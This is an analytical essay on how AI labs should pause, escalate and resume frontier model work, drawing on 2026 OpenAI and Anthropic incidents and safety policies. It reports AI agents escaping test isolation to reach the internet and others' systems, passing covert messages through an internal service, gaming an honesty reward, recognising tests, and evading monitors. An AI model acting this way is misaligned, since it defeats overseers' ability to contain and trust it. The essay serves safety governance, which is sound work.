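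Gruetzemacher adds that people should remove the threat before relaxing any containment, because otherwise they end up back where they started. He is describing a hostile system that leaves dormant copies of itself on other machines, and no lab has reported one. But OpenAI made a smaller version of this mistake on July 7, when it restarted its tests without changing the model.

### Weights outside the lab's control

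Most of these responses require the lab to control the computers that run the model. If a partner company hosts a copy, the lab needs the partner to agree in advance to follow the same ladder. No agreement can cover a copy the lab has published or someone has stolen. O'Brien and colleagues left openly released models out of their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

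*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that the authorities, too, could find it effectively impossible to stop people from running a dangerous model, because frontier models are small enough to run on a cluster of computers that nobody monitors. If only a limited group had the weights, the authorities might be able to step in, but they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

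A leak of one company's weights can also force another company to act. In the scenario where attackers threaten the vetted accounts, they use a rival's leaked model to work out how to get past the safeguards on a model that had been safe for six months. The targeted model's developer has to withdraw it, even though the model has not changed.

Publishing weights protects users from losing a model overnight, as GPT-4o's admirers did. A lab that wants to offer this protection can first run the model as a service for several months, while it can still limit, roll back or withdraw it, and then publish the weights. Five days of use exposed GPT-4o's flattery, but a fault that depends on someone finding a new way to use the model could easily surface after the trial ends.

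## How to define a trigger

Each response on the ladder needs a trigger that sets when staff should use it. A lab can base a trigger on what a model can do, what it has done, how many fixes have failed, how long staff have been unsure, or what people outside the lab report. A ladder needs several kinds of trigger because each kind misses dangers that another would catch.

### Five kinds of trigger

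A capability threshold is a level of skill at which the lab must add safeguards or stop. Its main advantage is that testers can look for the skill before the model has hurt anyone. But some dangers, such as GPT-4o's flattery of its users, involve no special skill. Models can also improve quickly between tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one hacking exercise in August 2025 and a later OpenAI model scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity.

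A behaviour trigger names something a model has done, such as connecting to the internet from a closed task. It can catch a model that passed every test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that was given to some staff and failed in ways the existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before it restored limited access. Because a behaviour trigger applies only after the model has acted, it works best for acts that do little damage themselves but often come before something worse.

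Staff can be required to escalate after a set number of failed fixes, such as two. The airway guidelines limit intubation attempts in the same way. This trigger is the most direct remedy for fixation because staff can apply it without knowing the cause of the problem or agreeing on how dangerous it is. It does not help when a fix only seems to work, as OpenAI's rebuilt service did for two days in July 2026. The lab also has to define failure and limit the length of each attempt, or staff could bundle five changes into one "fix" or keep a single attempt going all night. For the file-deleting agent in the earlier example, a fix might count as failed if the agent damages customers' files again within three days, by any method.

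A time limit on uncertainty sets how long staff may investigate before they must act. Without one, a team could examine ambiguous evidence for weeks. But the limit only starts after an alert, so it doesn't help staff notice a danger that raises none. The deadline may also push a tired responder to accept an innocent explanation just before time runs out.

Outside reports can reveal harm that the lab's own monitors missed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. Outside reports often arrive late and mixed with ordinary complaints, and a victim may not know whose model is responsible. A single report is usually a better reason to start an investigation with a deadline than to withdraw a model.

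### Current policy wording

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity shows how much of a capability threshold testers can check. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find flaws that a system's makers don't know about and write working attacks on them, known as zero-day exploits. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

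| OpenAI's wording | What testers can check | What they must judge |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Whether the attack works and the flaw was unknown | Very little |
| "of all severity levels" | How severe each flaw is | Whether one example at each level is enough |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems the model broke into | How many is "many", and which systems count as hardened and critical |
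| "without human intervention" | Whether anyone helped during the attack | Whether tools that people supplied beforehand count as help |
| "novel strategies" | Whether the attack succeeded | Whether it was new or a mixture of known methods |

Two testers could disagree about whether the same results make a model Critical. OpenAI reduced this problem with Astra by acting before it was certain. In early August 2026, it concluded that it could not "rule out" Critical capabilities and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the finding on September 1. If it had waited for confirmation, that work could have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

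Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has a more numerical threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of theirs. The company would also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation. In a footnote's example, AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, on a measure combining computing power and better algorithms, so double speed would mean an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one.

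Applying these numbers still takes a lot of judgement. Someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and decide whether it is "plausible" that automation caused a substantial part of the change. The threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons has no number, and applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons.

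Anthropic's policy states that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling out a crossing took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

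The policies also differ in what a crossed threshold obliges the company to do. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place. In one scenario, the current version commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. The commitment lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, but this commitment does not require it to delay if it is unsure how close its competitors are. OpenAI, by contrast, treated doubt about Astra as a reason to act.

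Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) addresses "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities" of the company's models, but both "severe" and "high-impact" need interpretation. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, which leaves a margin for error, and its assessments end with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas of risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment". OpenAI and Anthropic also largely decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold.

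### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August 2026 rule combines a behaviour trigger with a time limit. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning.

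If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively" show within half an hour that the alert is false. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. It adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run those models.

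In most organisations, a person who wants to stop a project has to make the case for stopping, so work continues if the evidence is unclear, as it did at OpenAI on June 27. The 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof, so unclear evidence leads to a pause. This gives researchers who want their run to continue a reason to help investigate quickly.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since proposed extending this principle to runs that have raised no alarm. It argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

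The 30-minute rule has gaps. OpenAI does not define "conclusively", and "expected" is weaker than "required". The deadline also applies only to alerts that the automated system ranks as most serious, so its coverage depends on how engineers have set up the ranking. The two half-hours can also run back to back, which would leave an agent running for an hour after the monitors first detect the activity. In at least one situation, OpenAI no longer waits for a person. If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

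### When to pause for a probable false alarm

Stopping work for an alarm that is probably false can still be the right decision. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the hourly harm of continuing if it is, and *C* the hourly cost of stopping. If staff let the work run for another hour, the expected harm is *p* × *H*, because the harm occurs only if the danger is real. If they pause, they pay *C* either way. They should therefore pause when

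*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

The second form shows how much evidence staff need before pausing. If the harm would be twice the cost of stopping, they should pause only when the danger is more likely than not. If it would be 50 times the cost, a chance above 2% is enough. If "conclusively" in OpenAI's rule means 99% certain, staff pause whenever the danger has more than a 1% chance of being real, which is right when the harm would be 100 times the cost.

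People tend to misjudge *p* when real dangers are rare. In an invented example, a monitor checks 100,000 research jobs, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. It flags 95% of the dangerous jobs (its sensitivity) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Dangerous jobs | Harmless jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| **Total** | **100** | **99,900** | **100,000** |

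Of the 1,094 alarms, only 95 are real, so *p* is about 8.7%. About 91% of alarms are false, even though the monitor rarely flags a harmless job, because harmless jobs far outnumber harmful ones. If *H* is 50 times *C*, the expected harm of running for another hour is 0.087 × 50*C*, or about 4.3*C*. This is more than *C*, the loss from pausing, so staff should pause.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of jobs that are dangerous. If one job in 10,000 were dangerous, *p* would fall to about 0.9%, and the expected harm would be less than half the cost of pausing. The two are equal at a base rate of about one in 4,700. OpenAI's August announcement gives neither a base rate nor error rates for its monitors, and a lab with few past incidents may not know its base rate to within a factor of ten. The lab can improve its estimate by recording how every alarm turned out.

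With these figures, letting a flagged job run for 30 minutes while staff investigate has an expected harm of about 2.2*C*, whereas pausing it for that time costs 0.5*C*. Staff should therefore pause first and investigate afterwards, unless each stop also has a large fixed cost, such as lost work. Suppose a 30-minute check clears 80% of false alarms and never clears a dangerous job. Staff who check first then stop 295 jobs instead of 1,094, and nearly a third of the 295 are dangerous. Even so, checking first is worthwhile only if the fixed cost of each stop exceeds that of about 2.3 hours of downtime. OpenAI's automatic stop for internet access fits the case for pausing first.

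The formula assumes that a pause prevents the harm. If an agent has already copied passwords, *H* should include only the harm that a pause can still prevent. *H* is also very hard to estimate for a rare disaster, and someone who wants a particular answer can easily choose a value that gives it. Both are further reasons to do the calculation before an emergency.

The formula also leaves out alarm fatigue. Researchers who have lost work to hundreds of false stops may try to bypass the monitor. The best remedy is a more accurate monitor. If the false alarm rate in the example fell from 1% to 0.1%, there would be only 195 alarms, and about half would be real.

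### How triggers fail

Vague words let people agree on a rule and then disagree about whether it applies. A lab can test for this by giving several staff a draft trigger and records of past incidents, then asking each person separately whether the trigger should have fired in each one. The experts who reviewed American airway claims reached only moderate agreement, even though they knew how each case had ended. If staff disagree often, the lab should rewrite the trigger.

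Precise wording can make a trigger too narrow. A trigger for "connecting to the internet" would have missed the first messages between OpenAI's agents in May 2026, because the agents left them on an internal service. A lab can address this by pairing a precise trigger that requires a stop with a broader one that requires only a review.

Labs can also move a threshold as a model approaches it. Some revisions are improvements, since a lab learns more about the danger over time, but outsiders may struggle to tell which ones. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The reason is sensible and the delay was trivial, but the company still relaxed the deadline after missing it. In May 2026 it also revised its threshold for new kinds of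 chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic publicly announces revisions to its thresholds, which its board has to approve, but readers may not know how close an unreleased model was to the old threshold. A stricter arrangement would apply a loosened threshold only to models whose training begins after the change, while tighter thresholds could apply immediately.

Some measures fail because a model can recognise or influence them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses "eval-awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, in connection with the company's fixed tests. If a model behaves well only during tests, a trigger based on test results will not fire. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a similar weakness, because research has found that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's actual motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,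 told Fortune that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

Staff can defeat a measure without meaning to deceive anyone. A team eager to release a model may not try very hard to bring out its most dangerous abilities. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. A team could also rate an alert as slightly less serious than it is, or decide that a returning fault is a new one and restart the count of failed fixes. The lab can reduce these temptations by having someone outside the project apply the trigger.

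No list of triggers will cover every danger. OpenAI had not seen its long-task model's failures before, so a trigger based on its existing tests would not have fired. A lab could let any employee demand a review, to be held within a few hours, much as hospitals let worried staff call an emergency team. Some of these reviews would be needless, but they would be far less disruptive than needless withdrawals.

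### Fixed rules or discretion

Supporters of discretion can point out that the same alert might come from an authorised hacking test or a real break-in, and that the person on call is better placed than a fixed trigger to tell which. Stopping a model also does more harm if hospitals are using it than if it is running an overnight experiment. The formula supports this argument, because *p*, *H* and *C* vary from case to case, and a fixed trigger leads to the wrong decision if they differ too much from the values used to set it.

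Anthropic left "flexibility in how risk thresholds are evaluated" in its policy for a related reason, because it does not yet know which tests will matter. It acknowledges the disadvantage that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is.

The case for fixed rules is that staff judge these quantities poorly in an emergency. In the example above, a responder who believes the chance of danger is 1% instead of 9% can justify carrying on, and nobody can prove them wrong at the time. The doctors who kept trying to intubate Elaine Bromiley may have made a similar error each time they tried a new instrument. Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. An auditor can check in the logs whether staff paused a job within 30 minutes, but will find it much harder to tell whether they weighed the probabilities fairly.

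The case for fixed rules is strongest when staff have only minutes to act and a mistaken stop does little harm and is easy to reverse. Pausing a single research job meets both conditions. Judging whether a new model is Critical does not, because the lab has weeks to consider the evidence and a mistake could delay a useful product for months. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on is a harder case because it may be both urgent and disruptive. The lab could set a deadline in advance but let a person make the decision, just as a doctor must see a patient who has a high early warning score but still chooses the treatment.

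A lab can also test whether its fixed triggers are too strict. If a trigger allows exceptions, staff who want to continue should have to write down their reason before the deadline. After a year, the lab can check how those cases turned out. If the danger was almost never real, the trigger is probably too sensitive and the lab can narrow it. If staff were often wrong to continue, the lab should stop allowing exceptions.

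## OpenAI's training pause of 2026 and the conditions for resuming

After a trigger stops work, a lab has to decide what would justify resuming it. In August 2026, much of OpenAI's most advanced training was on hold, and the company wrote most of its conditions for resuming during the pause.

### Two reasons to stop

OpenAI slowed down for two separate reasons, the first of which was the Hugging Face breach. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on any research job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It fairly soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. It used the two-week halt of reinforcement learning to strengthen its research systems and test them with simulated attacks.

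The other reason was Astra, which had no part in the breach. After several days of tests, OpenAI found on the night of August 6 that the model might be Critical. It told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

OpenAI did not give dates for the two-week halt. The company described it in the past tense on August 18, so it had probably begun by August 4, before the Astra finding. At a security conference that week, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In its September 1 case for releasing Astra, OpenAI also linked the halt to the breach. But in August it had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Both statements can be true, because the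 safeguards OpenAI built after the breach also had to contain a more capable model.

The largest run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI was holding back its larger runs for future versions of Astra, so both reasons applied to it. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 and released Astra to the public six days later, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

The evidence a lab needs before restarting depends on which of the two reasons led to the pause. After a breach, the lab has to show that it has found and fixed the cause. If the pause was for a dangerous capability, there may be no failure to fix, so the lab has to show that its safeguards would hold if the model misbehaved or someone misused it.

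### The cost of the pause

Smaller runs and customer products continued while OpenAI moved other research to new, more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. On August 18, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still paused. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at the company, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

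OpenAI did not publish the total cost of the pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the idle hardware and the delay to future products.

The new monitoring will eventually delay OpenAI more than the two-week halt did. The overhead of roughly 20% applies only to monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights), so The Next Web's phrase "a fifth of the machine" overstates it. If half the computing in a ten-week run is monitored inference, monitoring would stretch the run to eleven weeks on the same hardware, and two such runs would lose as much time as the halt.

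### The conditions, and who judged them

OpenAI published four main conditions that bear on restarting.

| Condition | When OpenAI wrote it | How to tell whether it has been met |
|---|---|---|
| Specify safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model | April 2025 | The standards exist on paper |
| Isolate risky jobs so that a single break-in does not open a way to the internet | After the breach | Attack the system and see what one break-in allows |
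| Monitor all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | After the breach | Check which jobs the monitors covered |
| Gather more evidence from smaller runs that models behave as intended, before the largest run proceeds | During the pause | OpenAI published no pass mark |

Only the first condition existed beforehand. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra within a day of its finding and continued the work that met them, so it never fully halted the model's development. It could argue that it went further than its rule required, since on August 7 it only suspected that Astra was Critical. But the rule does not bind OpenAI very tightly, because the company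 decides which safeguards are enough and can end a halt by writing a new standard.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework itself during the pause. One fair defence of writing conditions this late is that nobody at OpenAI had planned for agents that would turn a software service into a message board, so rules from 2025 could not have specified the right repair. However, people who write the conditions during a pause know which ones they can meet quickly. OpenAI could have decided in advance what kind of evidence a restart needs and who must accept it, and left the technical details until it understood the incident.

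OpenAI's September 1 statement does not name anyone who approved the August 28 restart. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee reviewed the repairs. The advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can reject them, and the committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Two days before the restart, OpenAI was still working on clearer rules about who could approve restarting a run. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood researchers did not cover the restart.

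### Anthropic's position

On August 14, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. The company was not broadly slowing its development.

But according to the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

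On August 31, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. In July it had found three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, because an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with the software that scores them) for several weeks.

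Anthropic's August 14 position was that its models' growing capabilities did not require a halt. It then paused particular tests and environments to add monitoring and strengthen their isolation, as it told Axios in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses do not strictly contradict its earlier position, but they show that its existing safeguards were not good enough for all of its work to continue.

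The strongest objection to Anthropic's position is that its safeguards had not noticed the failures. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that Anthropic found out only through a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. A letter from Representative Casar's office made a similar point about an April incident that went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic's first review also missed some transcripts, and the company later found a fourth incident, from January. A company can reasonably continue because its safeguards work, but it needs some evidence that they would reveal a failure.

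### Readings of OpenAI's pause

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour.

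*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the slowdowns at both companies "a good first step" but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Toner's standard needs something like the verifiable pacing Adler wants to be useful to outsiders. Unless OpenAI publishes a pass mark for the largest run, nobody outside the company can tell whether it took enough time.

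### Why a partial fix looks like a cure

A lab faces pressure to resume as soon as it stops work, because its hardware and researchers sit idle while rivals carry on. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow the whole field if needed. That could ease the pressure from rivals, but no lab could rely on it that August.

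Evidence that a repair has worked takes much longer to gather. Suppose a fault in a training run appears once every 30 days on average. Even if the repair did nothing, the chance of not seeing the fault for 14 days would be *e*^(−14/30), or about 63%. It would take about 90 days without the fault for that chance to fall to 5%. Days when the run is switched off don't count, because the fault cannot appear then.

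In July, OpenAI had made the mistake of resuming its tests after rebuilding one service, and agents were back on the internet a day later. It took far more care in August, but the September incident, in which a network filter and the automatic stop both failed, came only 23 days after the restart. The agent involved may not have belonged to the restarted run, but OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening both kinds of safeguard that failed, its network isolation and its ability to interrupt dangerous activity.

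### A rule for restarting

A lab could write a rule that requires staff to understand the cause and test the fix before restarting. Work would then resume in stages, and a named person who did not run the project would have to approve each stage.

The July failure is good evidence for the first requirement, because OpenAI repaired the service without asking what the model had learned. Anthropic handled a smaller problem better in February, while training its model Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and that it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. They traced the notes to environments whose instructions did mention a reviewer. They then discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared.

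Requiring a complete explanation could keep a run halted forever, because researchers often can't fully explain what a model does. A more practical standard is that staff can reproduce the fault and remove it. Anthropic came close to meeting this standard after its summer incidents. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The company still does not consider cheating in training the only cause of its incidents.

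OpenAI's work on Astra is one example of how to test a fix. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face breach, and planted tempting targets in the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The older model's failures show that the test can detect the fault.

These results are less reassuring about the largest run, because OpenAI published them to support the release of Astra and the run was for Astra's successors. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, and the monitors meant to catch later misbehaviour are becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. *Safety experts warn novel design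 of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* (Kahn, 2026) reports similar worries about later models.

Both companies returned to work in stages. OpenAI cleared jobs individually and tried smaller runs before the largest one. Anthropic restarted most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk environments paused until someone had reviewed them by hand or an updated monitor was ready. In April, it had similarly frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. It found problems in more than 10% of them, and a general restart would have put those back into training. Stages also make a pause less disruptive, since safe work can resume while staff examine the rest. The lab should decide in advance how long each stage lasts and what result would return the work to the previous stage.

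The case offers the least evidence on the independent approver, because neither company has described using one. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, which left those environments in training for too long. It does not say whether the reviewers had a stake in the work continuing. The vaccine trials are a better precedent because they had independent safety boards. A lab that wants the same protection has to choose its approver before the pause, when nobody knows whose project will be paused.

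## Who may order a stop

Before a pause, a lab has to decide who may order it, as well as who may approve restarting the work. These jobs suit different people because an approver can take days to decide, while someone who sees an agent breaking into another company's systems has minutes. In the invented example of the agent that deleted customers' files, the lab lost a night because nobody on the evening call knew who could order a rollback.

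### Four ways to assign the authority

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Who may stop | Speed | Likely errors | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Minutes after someone notices | Needless stops, or silence from staff who fear the consequences | Indirect, through managers who want the work finished |
| The on-call team, which reports afterwards | Minutes, at any hour | Explaining away an alert for lack of context | Fairly low |
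| A named officer | Minutes to hours, depending on who answers the phone | One person's blind spots | High if the officer reports to whoever wants the release |
| A committee or board | Hours to days | Waiting for more evidence | High for executives, lower for independent directors |

Giving every employee the power to order a stop lets whoever sees a problem first act on it. Hospitals do something similar when they let any ward nurse summon an emergency team, but that team only comes to look at the patient, whereas a stop interrupts work. Suppose each of a lab's 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of ordering a needless stop in a given year. The chance of at least one such stop that year is about 63%. A lab can easily tolerate that risk if the stop pauses a single research job, but it will want to let fewer people order a stop that takes a public model away from millions of users.

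An on-call team is awake and trained, and it already has the controls. But it sees one alert at a time, as on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test did not need to stop. The duty to report afterwards partly makes up for this, because an officer who receives every report may notice that three small incidents involve the same model. The team should have to report decisions to continue as well as decisions to stop.

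Naming one officer makes it clear who is responsible, something the staff in Elaine Bromiley's operating theatre could not agree on. The officer can also consider things an on-call engineer may know little about, such as which hospitals use the model. But the lab then depends on one person's judgement and on being able to reach them, so it needs a deputy with the same powers. An officer who works for the head of product, and whose pay that person sets, will also find it hard to cancel that person's launch.

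Committees are better at questions that can be decided slowly, such as whether OpenAI's model Astra had reached the Critical level, because their members know different things and have time to argue. They do badly when a decision is needed urgently in the middle of the night. Independent directors have less at stake in a launch date than executives do, but they usually learn about a model from those executives.

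A lab can combine the four. The on-call team might pause jobs and remove tools, a duty officer might order a rollback, and a committee might decide whether a withdrawal should last for months. If bigger responses require more senior people, staff may wait for those people to arrive. The on-call team therefore needs at least one response that contains most of the harm while the others assemble, such as cutting off the model's tools.

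### One to stop, several to resume

Under an asymmetric rule, one person may stop work but several must agree to resume it. A needless pause of one job wastes some hardware time, and the group can correct it within hours. If the work continues when it should have stopped, the damage may be permanent.

Suppose five people watch a training run and independently judge whether it is dangerous. If it is, each has a 30% chance of recognising that. If it is harmless, each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous.

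| Rule for stopping | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 83% | 23% |
| At least three of the five | 16% | 0.1% |

Requiring a majority prevents almost all needless stops but lets about five in six dangerous runs continue. The first rule is better when a missed danger would do far more harm than a needless pause.

The same arithmetic supports requiring several people to approve a restart. If three approvers decide independently and each has a 30% chance of accepting a repair that does not work, the chance that all three accept it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if each has a 10% chance of rejecting a good repair, at least one will do so 27% of the time, and the stop will last longer than it should. A lab can limit the delay by setting a date for the decision and asking anyone who objects to write down what evidence would change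 their mind.

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but colleagues who read the same dashboard do not. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026, none of the leaders handling the incident had the earlier reports about the agents' message board. Adding two more leaders with the same information would have changed little. The approvers should include someone who gets information from a different source, such as an outside evaluator or a researcher who studies model behaviour.

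The asymmetric rule works less well when stopping the model can injure people. If a hospital is using the model, one person might be allowed to stop only the riskiest functions until a second person confirms a full withdrawal.

### Who decides at three labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published something about who makes safety decisions. Most of it concerns planned decisions, such as whether to release a model.

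| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and staff, sometimes outsiders | Its own testers, with outside experts where needed |
| Who decides | Senior leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| Who can overrule | A board committee can delay a launch | The board and a separate trust, in one kind of case | Unclear |
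| What is left unstated | Who may withdraw a public model | What happens if the two disagree, and who acts at night | Which council decides, and who acts in an emergency |

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, but the company's leaders decide. In 2024 OpenAI made the board's Safety and Security Committee independent, with the authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. This power is of limited use against a model that is still in training or already in service.

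OpenAI has incident response teams that can act to contain harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, does not identify who leads those teams or how far their authority extends, and the response plan that might specify this is unpublished. The 30-minute rule is more definite and follows the on-call design, since OpenAI expects the staff who answer a serious alert to pause the activity themselves.

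In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. The governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. Spreading the work across groups might bring safety staff closer to the teams they check, but it might also leave nobody clearly responsible. At the least, a lab that abolishes a post has to reassign every power its escalation ladder gave that post.

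At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Anthropic then informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The officer must approve relevant decisions about models and so appears able to block them, but the policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive disagrees.

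The exception applies when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its own models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, treats this as extra oversight for special cases. The requirement resembles the asymmetric rule, because more people have to agree when the company most wants to keep up with its rivals. In every other case, the board and the trust hear about the decision after the two executives have made it.

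Anthropic's staff cannot stop a model under this policy, but they can report a possible breach of it, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who does not work for the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, it can go to a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports, which is too slow for an emergency, but the company promises to tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk.

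Anthropic revised the policy five times between February and July 2026. In April it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it changed who was guaranteed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Staff who see only a redacted version are less able to object.

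Google DeepMind is the vaguest of the three. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework required a response plan for a model that reached an alert threshold, and one or more corporate councils would approve the plan. The company named three councils as examples but did not specify which would handle a given case. It might pause deployment or development if it could not find adequate safeguards. The April 2026 version still relies on the company's internal judgement.

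### The government order of June 12, 2026

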